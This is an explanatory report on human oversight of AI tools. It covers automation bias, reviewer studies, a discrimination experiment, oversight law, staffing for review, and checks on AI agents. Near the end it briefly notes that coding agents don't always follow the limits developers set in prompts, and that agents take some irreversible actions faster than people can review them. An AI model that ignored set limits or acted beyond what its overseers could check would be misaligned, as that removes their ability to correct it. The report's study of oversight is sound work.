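| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
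| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse than no help |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The full output helped most when it was right and did harm when it was wrong, even though the team had warned people in several places that it could be misleading. Only the quotes helped when the output was right without doing harm when it was wrong. A verdict alone did no clear harm, so the combination of a verdict and support for it seems to have misled people.

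The evidence for showing quotes is weaker than the table suggests. Overall accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but the team compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them had worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would have been up to 19%. The 69.3% figure is also higher than the two figures in the first row imply, so the eight-point gain when the AI was right may be overstated.

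The team later repeated the test when people in the same pool had more practice. The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. The evidence that persuasive output does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotes help.

Asking several people helped more than any form of AI assistance. In a follow-up in which everyone saw the quotes, individuals judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, while the majority answer was correct for 84.5%. Using these majority answers for the 280 sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the majority answers came from people who had no help, accuracy was 89.3%. Practice probably explains part of the gap between 89.3% and 91.3%, because more experienced people without help later raised the figure to 90.3%.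 The team also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which it measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

A firm that copies this arrangement with only one reviewer per case should expect a smaller gain. A firm that uses several would need to keep their answers separate until all of them have decided, because a reviewer who has seen another's answer is no longer an independent check.

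### Anchoring on the first answer

Someone who sees an answer before forming their own may use it as a starting point and look mainly for reasons to keep it. This is called anchoring, and it can happen as easily with a colleague's answer as with a tool's. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict missed about a third of the threats they would otherwise have caught.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2023 in which measures such as requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance, but they don't report by how much. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, every clinician gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the results give some idea of what reviewers do once they see the AI's answer. These percentages come from the counts in the earlier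 table.

| Study | Right first answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | Wrong first answers kept when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 9% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 14% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 10% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 15% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 15% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 22% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 36% | 23% |

Clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's mostly kept their right answers, but in five of the seven studies they also kept most of their wrong ones. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. None of these studies had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much of this was due to the order. The results suggest that judging first suits reviewers who are at least as good as the tool, but may lose much of the benefit of a tool that is better than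 they are.

Working through each case as if there were no tool also takes the reviewer time, so a firm could reserve this approach for the cases where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

Prompting people to reflect takes less effort than having them judge first. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that asking people to consider their own confidence can help. They also cite a 2025 study in which walking people through the AI's steps could reduce blind reliance but could also make them rely on the AI too little. Judging first has the same trade-off, so a firm that tries either should count mistaken overrides as well as errors caught.

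### Errors that hardly ever come up

A clerk who reviews 50 recommendations a day will see about one error a day if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, but only about one every 20 working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. By then she will have checked a thousand recommendations, found almost all of them correct, and learned to see checking as unnecessary. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described may not apply exactly, because reading invoices is more active than watching a dial, but the clerk also has little reason to keep looking when she so rarely finds anything wrong.

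One remedy is to send reviewers only the cases where the AI has low confidence. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong about 12% of all the sentences but almost 40% of the 280 low-confidence ones, so sending people only those sentences more than tripled the share of errors in their queue.

However, this arrangement leaves more than half of the AI's errors unreviewed. Of about 236 errors, about 111 were in the low-confidence group, and the other 125 or so were in cases where the AI was confident. A firm would therefore also have to check a sample of the confident cases, where errors are again rare.

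Jain and colleagues did not test whether people became more alert because errors were more common. A firm could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same 20 wrong outputs, mixed with 80 right ones for one group and 980 for the other, and comparing how many errors each group catches. Margondai and colleagues recommend putting known errors into the ordinary queue. This would also raise the error rate, but reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors.

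### No independent information

A reviewer who has only an AI tool's summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. If the tool reports that a supplier delivered 40 chairs, the reviewer needs to see the delivery note or call the warehouse to check.

The quotes in the DeepMind study were a partial remedy. They came word for word from web pages, and people could compare them with the sentence or search for themselves. But the AI chose the quotes. If it missed the one page that contradicted the sentence, people who read only the quotes would have missed it too. Jain and colleagues think the quotes may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why the quotes did no harm.

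Reviewers are also more useful when the cases they find difficult differ from those the AI tends to get wrong. The AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on sentences where it was confident to 60.5% on those where it was not. On the same sentences, the accuracy of the majority answer from people working without help fell less, from about 82% to 71.3%. A reviewer who had learned the job from the AI's explanations might lose that advantage.

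### Accepting advice that fits one's own view

People may also check a recommendation less carefully when they like it. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Such officers could still catch faulty advice that contradicts their judgment, but would also resist good advice that contradicts a prejudice.

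*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers compared responses to an algorithm's predictions and a human expert's, and found no sign of automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

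An average catch rate can hide differences between groups. A reviewer might correct nine in ten of the errors that harm one group of applicants but only half of those that harm another, and still have an acceptable average. To find such differences, a firm has to measure catch rates and overrides separately for each group.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. In a separate game, they received a loan that tripled in value and then chose how much to pay back.

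The team trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 91–92% to 84.5%. The team did not test the models on separate cases, so all these accuracies may be too high.

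In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Both AIs graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The team told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. The professionals earned more if the person they hired did more sums or the person they lent to repaid more.

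The reviewers chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. A weak influence can have a visible effect when it works in the same direction across more than 5,000 choices.

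Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low rate to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than to automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those without one.

The team had told the professionals that the AI discriminated, so the equal rates don't show a failure to notice discrimination. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, as an employee might in a firm that rewards results and rarely checks how people achieve them. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the power to override an AI aren't enough to prevent discrimination. It provides little evidence about whether people would notice a bias that nobody had mentioned.

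The study by Gaudeul and colleagues is also weaker evidence of selective following than they suggest. They conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but someone who ignored the AI completely would also agree with it more often in that case. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so neither AI seems to have strengthened that effect.

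The team then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. The volunteers were positive about using AI at work, especially for analysing data. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and when its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions and the AI's had turned out well.

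The professionals thought their main advantage was in judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They could not use this advantage in the experiment, because the team had deliberately limited the AI to information that the professionals could also see. Overseers who can phone a referee might do better than these professionals did.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend guidelines for overriding the AI, a way for overseers to record their reasons, and data on each overseer's performance and biases. The team did not test these proposals, which respond to requests from the volunteers.

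Later studies found the opposite problem, with people too ready to agree with the AI. Bono's analysts and the DeepMind participants were judging whether something was malicious or true, which may leave less room for personal preference than choosing whom to hire. A firm has to measure which problem its own reviewers have rather than assume one.

### Explanations and training

An explanation can expose a faulty step in the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In earlier research, explanations had no effect on how much the Dutch police officers trusted the recommendations. In a 2024 study of disinformation cited by Jain and colleagues, written explanations could improve non-experts' accuracy but led to blind trust when the AI was wrong.

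Their own results are consistent with that study. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with both sets of results, because accuracy rises when people follow a mostly correct AI more often. In the DeepMind study, showing two opposing arguments avoided the over-reliance but also removed the benefit.

Practice had a larger effect. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind experiments, the accuracy of people working alone without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Some of that gain may have come from weaker participants dropping out, and practice at checking facts isn't the same as training on a particular tool's failures. However, Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people and AI together were more likely to outperform either alone if the people had training on the strengths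 and weaknesses of both.

That makes training on known failures promising, but it needs careful testing. A firm could show half its overseers examples of the tool's past mistakes, such as invoices where it confused two suppliers with similar names, and then give everyone new cases. These should also include other kinds of mistake, because overseers watching for supplier names may pay less attention to amounts. The Joint Research Centre's result is another reason for caution, since its professionals knew about the AI's main fault and still followed the AI just as often.

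### Why a more reliable tool can lower joint performance

The break-even rule allows fewer mistaken overrides when a tool is more reliable, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change.

In the DeepMind data, the AI made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, while the majority answer from people without help would have made about 292. People did better than the AI on the other 280 sentences, so they could improve or worsen the result depending on which sentences they decided.

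If reviewers respond to a reliable tool by accepting everything, they add cost and delay without catching any errors. If they keep overriding it as often as before, most of their overrides will be wrong. The clinicians in the four studies without synergy mostly had the second problem. Jain and colleagues also cite a consistent result from 2024, in which an AI that criticises other AI output did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

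When a tool is highly reliable, it is safer to have reviewers decide only the cases where a trial has found that they do better than the tool, and to have someone else check a sample of the rest.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms.

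The policies assume that an official can recognise a bad recommendation and correct it. Green begins by arguing that the evidence suggests people cannot do this. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases and little time.

This is too strong as a general claim. Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies above, and people in the DeepMind study improved on the AI's results when they received the right cases. But those successes were in diagnosis and fact-checking. Hiring and lending are closer to what Green was writing about, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did not prevent discrimination in those decisions.

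Green then argues that ineffective oversight does its own harm by making flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its recommendations. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

Whether this is right depends on what the agency would do without an oversight policy. The policy has made matters worse if the agency would otherwise abandon the tool, but even a mediocre overseer might be an improvement if it would otherwise run the tool without oversight. The Joint Research Centre's experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether adding an overseer improves decisions.

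Defenders of oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, identifies two in the literature. Oversight assigns responsibility to a person, since an AI system has no legal liability, and it allows for empathy and attention to individual circumstances. But an official with two minutes per case and no power to change the outcome can provide neither, so the reply works only for oversight better than the kind Green criticises.

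Green concludes that institutions should have to justify human oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the agency's proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

The strongest practical objection is that this could delay useful tools while the existing process, which may be worse, faces no such test. An agency could answer the objection by measuring its officials' unaided decisions in the same trial, although rare, severe errors would still be hard to measure.

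European guidance has moved towards part of Green's position. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. An agency could fail that standard even with a person present. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and argues for continuous, rigorous assessment, because oversight could otherwise make things worse for the people affected.

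The DeepMind results support continuous assessment over a single test before adoption. If an agency had approved the fact-checker's quotes as an aid based on the earlier round, it would have relied on a benefit that the team no longer found once people had more practice.

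## What the overseer's role requires

The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that an overseer needs more than a warning and a formal right to override. The role has six requirements, and failing to meet any one of them can make the others useless.

| What the overseer needs | What can go wrong without it when screening files |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | The analyst doesn't know that a price list is still secret, and releases it. |
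| Knowledge of how the tool fails | She trusts the tool on scanned documents, which it reads badly. |
| Access to evidence | She sees the file and the tool's score, but not the contract that says who may receive the file. |
| Time | She has 30 seconds for each file, so she accepts the tool's verdict. |
| Power to stop or reverse the tool | She notices that payroll files are getting through, but only the supplier can change the settings. |
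| Protection when using that power | She holds a file, a sale falls through, and her manager marks her down for it. |

The list combines requirements from two studies. Gaube and colleagues name understanding, control, time, resources and clear responsibilities. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten executives in Spain who oversee AI in airlines, hotels, banks and shops, plus a nuclear engineer and a cybersecurity specialist for comparison. The interviewees put more weight on independence and the ability to work with other departments. Neither study measured how many more errors an overseer catches when an employer meets a given requirement.

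### Knowledge and evidence

A bank manager told Salgado-Criado about a customer who wrote to the support team, "You must be proud of what you just did." The bank's AI classified the message as joyful. Anyone who knows the business can see the customer is angry. An overseer who also knows that the tool misreads sarcasm can search for similar messages instead of waiting to come across one.

A better tool can't easily replace the overseer's knowledge of the task. Armstrong and Shah describe staff at the drug company BMS who assemble drug approval applications from the work of many experts. A novice could do this with help from human experts she trusted, but not with an AI tool, because she couldn't tell whether its content was right. An experienced colleague could check and correct the same content.

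Overseers need to know how the tool fails so they can tell when to override it. The employer has to provide this knowledge, ideally from a trial on the firm's own cases. In PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), a survey of IT leaders, 92% expressed high confidence in their ability to override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. The two figures use different thresholds, and PwC, a consultancy that advises on AI, doesn't say how many people answered.

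The overseer also needs facts that the tool didn't have. For a flagged file, these might be who the recipient is, the terms of the contract with that recipient, and whether the contents are already public, which a colleague may know. Executives in the Spanish interviews thought it crucial for overseers to have open channels to the departments that hold such facts. One analyst pointed out that a pricing tool can set a sensible price for a dress without any information about whether people want to wear it.

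AI can weaken those channels. A financial firm told Armstrong and Shah it was worried that staff would collaborate less as they used more generative AI. If employees ask a tool what the legal department would probably say, they have less reason to talk to the lawyers, and an overseer may later find she doesn't know whom to call.

### Lessons from older automated systems

Armstrong and Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draw on decades of research into pilots, control-room operators and factory technicians to identify three conditions for good supervision. Supervisors need to understand what is happening and why (situational awareness), trust the system when it deserves trust, and have a manageable mental workload.

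Employers can test the first and last of these with existing methods. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an evaluator pauses a simulated task and asks people what is going on. A firm could stop a training session and ask the analyst which files are waiting, where they are going and why the tool flagged them. NASA's Task Load Index is a questionnaire about how demanding people found the work. An employer could use both to compare two screen designs before choosing one.

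Trust is harder to get right. An operator can learn how a particular machine behaves, but generative AI can give different answers to the same question, and its users can't see why. Armstrong and Shah therefore think employers must set up practices that show staff when to rely on it. One such practice is regularly telling overseers which of their decisions turned out to be wrong.

Older industries also train people for rare events. The Spanish interviews point to simulators like those in nuclear power, based on logs of past incidents. A file analyst could practise on last year's leaks mixed with ordinary files, and in one session the tool could break down and the queue suddenly triple.

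The design of the job matters too. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while people who look after automated factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Generative AI could produce either kind of job. An analyst who only clicks "block" or "release" 97 times a day has the duller kind. If she also investigates why the tool keeps flagging the same harmless form, and can get that fixed, she uses more skill and shortens her queue.

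A firm should also try out the role with ordinary staff. A property company in the MIT study first tested its AI tools with its best brokers, but their needs differed from those of less experienced brokers, and the pilot failed. The study, which Google helped to fund, is based on interviews about early experiments. It did not test whether overseers working under these conditions catch more errors.

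### How many people the work takes

In the file-screening example, an analyst who spends three minutes on each of the 484 flagged files needs about 24 hours a week. Checking all 10,000 files would take 500 hours. If each analyst can spend 30 hours a week on checking, the firm needs one analyst to check the flagged files or 17 to check all 10,000.

More checking does not always mean fewer leaks. The table below uses three assumptions: an analyst recognises 90% of the restricted files she sees, as before; she releases every harmless file; and a second analyst's mistakes are unrelated to hers.

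| What people check | Files checked | Hours a week | Restricted files that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and every flagged file stays blocked | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flagged files | 484 | 24 | 29 |
| Flagged files, then each release a second time | 797 | 40 | 12 |
| Every file | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

The option in the first row results in the fewest leaks but leaves 294 harmless files blocked. Of the other three, a second check on releases is the best use of time. It takes about 16 hours and stops 17 leaks, or roughly one an hour. Reading the 9,516 files that the tool let through would take 476 hours and find about nine leaks, or one every 53 hours.

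The figure of 12 is optimistic, because a file that misled one analyst is more likely than average to mislead another. If the second analyst caught only half of the first one's mistakes, about 20 restricted files would leave. That is the same result as checking everything, but it would take less than a tenth of the hours.

Averages also don't show slow cases or busy days. If one flagged file in ten takes 15 minutes because the analyst has to phone someone, the first check takes 34 hours instead of 24. If half the week's flagged files arrive on Friday, that day's files take 12 hours to check. A firm needs spare capacity for such days, or a rule that files stay blocked until someone has time to read them.

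Managers can also calculate the time per file from the hours available. A manager who allows ten hours a week for 484 files has in effect set a limit of 74 seconds a file. The firm can then test how many restricted files its analysts recognise when they have 74 seconds for each file.

### When output grows faster than review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

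Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. In the team's more cautious model, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, AI use accounts for an increase to 1.46 times the earlier level.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, because there were also more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

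| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, partly because the total number of changes tripled.

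A manager could find two other figures reassuring. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence about quality, because it measures how often changes pass review. If reviewers become more lenient, the rate can stay high while the code gets worse. It does show that most of the extra work went into the product instead of piling up in a queue.

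Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. Over the next one or two weeks, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably treat all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. Reverts therefore don't reveal undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain next year.

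The two rates also can't show whether the remaining reviews catch errors. The rates might stay flat because human reviewers catch everything important, because the AI reviewers do, or because the code had few serious errors. To distinguish these explanations, the company would have to measure how many known errors its reviewers find.

Other papers also report reduced review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Changes from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less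 scrutiny than those from core members, although changes from people who know the code less well probably need more checking.

He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track which code nobody reads any more. Their company had unlimited AI budgets and strong management support, so it may have faced this pressure earlier than most.

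### Power, protection and blame

An overseer's powers have to suit the tool's speed and the harm it can do. She may be able to reverse a wrong payment, but she can't undo the leak of a customer list to a competitor, so restricted files need to stay blocked until she reviews them. For tools that act too fast for anyone to step in, the Spanish executives relied on automatic alarms and limits to contain the damage until a person could find the cause.

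An overseer may also need to do more than reject single outputs. A retailer's pricing tool set prices for the highest margins, but shops sometimes needed to clear old stock. Correcting prices one by one would not have solved the problem, so the overseer had to be able to change the tool's priorities.

Salgado-Criado would not call someone who decides every case an overseer, because that person is part of the process. On this view, an overseer is someone outside the process who can change or withdraw the whole arrangement. Gaube and colleagues' definition covers both roles. Whichever definition a firm uses, someone other than the file analyst should check how well she and the tool perform together.

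An overseer has responsibility without control when her firm blames her for harm she could not have prevented. If the analyst checks only flagged files, 29 restricted files leave in a typical week, and she never saw 10 of them. A manager who holds her accountable for all 29 is blaming her for the 10 that the tool failed to flag. Salgado-Criado cites a 2019 argument that companies can use overseers as scapegoats in this way.

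Splitting responsibility between departments can leave an overseer with conflicting instructions. In a PwC survey, the technology department was accountable for AI-supported decisions in 63% of organisations, although other departments often made those decisions and dealt with the consequences. For example, a sales director who wants files released quickly and a technology director who is accountable for leaks may tell the same analyst to do opposite things.

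Overseers need protection because the disruption from stopping a tool is usually visible at once, while the harm prevented may never be. If an overseer blocks a file, colleagues will notice the delayed sale but may never learn that she prevented a leak. Firms often judge analysts on business results, which also depend on things analysts can't control, such as competitors and the weather. It is fairer to judge an override by what the overseer knew at the time.

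Protection shouldn't cover carelessness. Armstrong and Shah have the opposite worry, that workers will pass on polished AI output without checking it because nobody traces the errors back to them. They suggest random extra checks, as in airport security, to keep people attentive. A firm can act on both concerns by backing an analyst who held a harmless file for a good reason and questioning one who released 50 files without opening them.

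### What the law requires of the person

Several laws now contain provisions about the person who oversees an AI tool or takes part in its decisions. These laws apply in different situations, and some have not taken effect.

| Rule | Applies to | What it requires of the person | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI, including many tools for hiring and managing staff | Competence, training, authority and support, with the means to override and stop the system | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
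| EU AI Act, Article 4 | AI systems in general | No set level of knowledge, but employers must support staff in gaining it | In force, as amended in July 2026 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone | Real influence over the decision | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of decision | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | In force since February 2026 |
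| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions about people, including jobs | Ability to interpret the output, a review of it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | In force, with a January 2027 deadline for existing uses |
| California bill SB 947 | Firing and discipline | Review and corroboration of the AI's assessment | Passed by the legislature, so employers should check whether and when it applies |

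Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. These companies must design the systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 binds the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

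Together, the two articles cover most of the six requirements, but they set no minimum time per case and no catch rate. *Better together* also criticises the Act for saying too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. Article 26 does not expressly protect the overseer from reprisals, whereas Article 38 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids employers to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job.

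Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendments did not suspend duties that already applied.

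Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that employers must still take measures to help staff understand AI, but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. An overseer of a high-risk system will need more than this, because Article 26 requires her to be competent.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. When an exception applies, they can usually still contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

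Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The new rules allow more automated decisions than the old ones, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

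California's privacy regulations give the most concrete test. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who receives a score with no supporting evidence would probably fail the second requirement.

SB 947 would ban employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* reports that a person would have to review and corroborate the decision when an AI system was the main evaluator. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that workers would have rights to notice and to data. All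 three accounts predate the governor's decision on the bill. The governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, so employers should check whether this one became law and when it takes effect.

Suppose the firm wants to dismiss a salesman because its tool flagged 30 of the files he sent. About 60% of the tool's flags are false alarms, so perhaps 18 of those files were harmless. A manager who sees only the number of flags and signs the dismissal letter has probably not been meaningfully involved under British law, and would fail California's test. She would need to open the files, hear the salesman's explanation and be free to keep him on. Under SB 947, she would also have to corroborate the tool's assessment if it was the main basis for the dismissal. In the EU, the high-risk duties could also apply from December 2027 if the tool is meant to monitor and evaluate staff.

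Merely blocking a file would rarely trigger the rules on decisions about people. The firm should still keep file screening separate from discipline, or its analysts may end up gathering evidence against colleagues without the training or information to do it fairly.

### A role description for the file-screening example

The firm in the example could give two analysts this description. Each has 30 hours a week for the role.

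| | **File-release analyst** |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Stop restricted files from leaving the firm, and release harmless ones without needless delay. |
| **Weekly work** | One analyst checks the 484 flagged files (24 hours). The other rechecks every file due for release (16 hours). They also check 100 of the riskiest files that the tool let through (5 hours). The remaining 15 hours are for phone calls, busy days and training. |
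| **Knowledge of the task** | The firm's rules on restricted data, its main customers and contracts, and who can say whether a document is public. |
| **Knowledge of the tool** | Its miss and false-alarm rates, the kinds of file it gets wrong, and any recent changes. Each analyst practises on past errors before starting. |
| **Evidence** | The full file, the sender, the recipient, the relevant contract and the tool's reason for flagging it. |
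| **Time** | Three minutes for an ordinary file and longer if needed. Unread files stay blocked. If the queue exceeds one day's work, the security manager provides help or accepts the delay. |
| **Powers** | Hold or release any file. Put the tool into a mode that blocks all outgoing files from a department, without asking first. Require the tool's owner to investigate a repeated error within two working days. |
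| **Protection** | No penalty for holding a file for a reason recorded at the time, even if it proves harmless. Sales managers have no say in the analysts' appraisals or pay. |
| **Accountable for** | Opening each file, recording reasons, and reporting patterns of error. |
| **Not accountable for** | Restricted files that the tool let through and nobody assigned to the analysts. The security manager answers for those and for the tool's settings. |
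| **Limits of the role** | The analysts don't decide on discipline. A trained manager investigates any suspected misconduct separately. |
| **Measures** | Share of restricted files caught, share of harmless files held, and time to release. The security manager reviews all three every month and does not set a target for the number of files released. |

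## Where to place human checks on AI agents

The file-release analyst judges one output at a time, and each flagged file stays blocked until she decides. AI agents can do far more before anyone sees a result. An agent asked to clear a backlog of supplier invoices might search a mailbox, correct the ledger, write to suppliers and schedule payments.

An overseer has to judge an agent's actions as well as its output. An agent could produce a correct ledger but send a confidential contract to the wrong supplier along the way, and checking the ledger wouldn't reveal that.

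An overseer can't correct every action afterwards, because some can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents running on its AI model, Claude. It classes only 0.8% of them as irreversible (emailing a customer, for example), but that is still about 8,000 actions.

Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August. At that ratio, a person who only watched agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of their work, so a firm has to choose which work people check.

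### Four forms of oversight work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The researchers found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

| Form | What developers do | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
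| Limits set beforehand | Restrict the agent's settings, list forbidden actions, write standing instructions | Failures that someone has met before or can imagine | Set-up time, often with little information about how the agent works |
| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | Misunderstood goals and unsuitable methods | Time spent explaining, which can exceed the time the agent saves |
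| Watching during the run | Follow the agent's log, and pause or stop it | An agent that is stuck or off course | Attention, and often a fresh start |
| Review afterwards | Read the output, test it and have the agent fix it | Mistakes in the finished work | Slow reading of unfamiliar work, repeated after each fix |

The developers put very different amounts of work into setting limits. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did, partly because they mostly relied on prompts, which an agent doesn't always follow.

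During planning, people can catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. One developer gave the example of asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes a program that always makes the same stop, but the developer wanted to be able to set how long the stop lasts. A person would probably have asked what the developer wanted. Developers don't always know in advance which details an agent needs, so some spell out things that seem obvious to them, such as which programming language to use.

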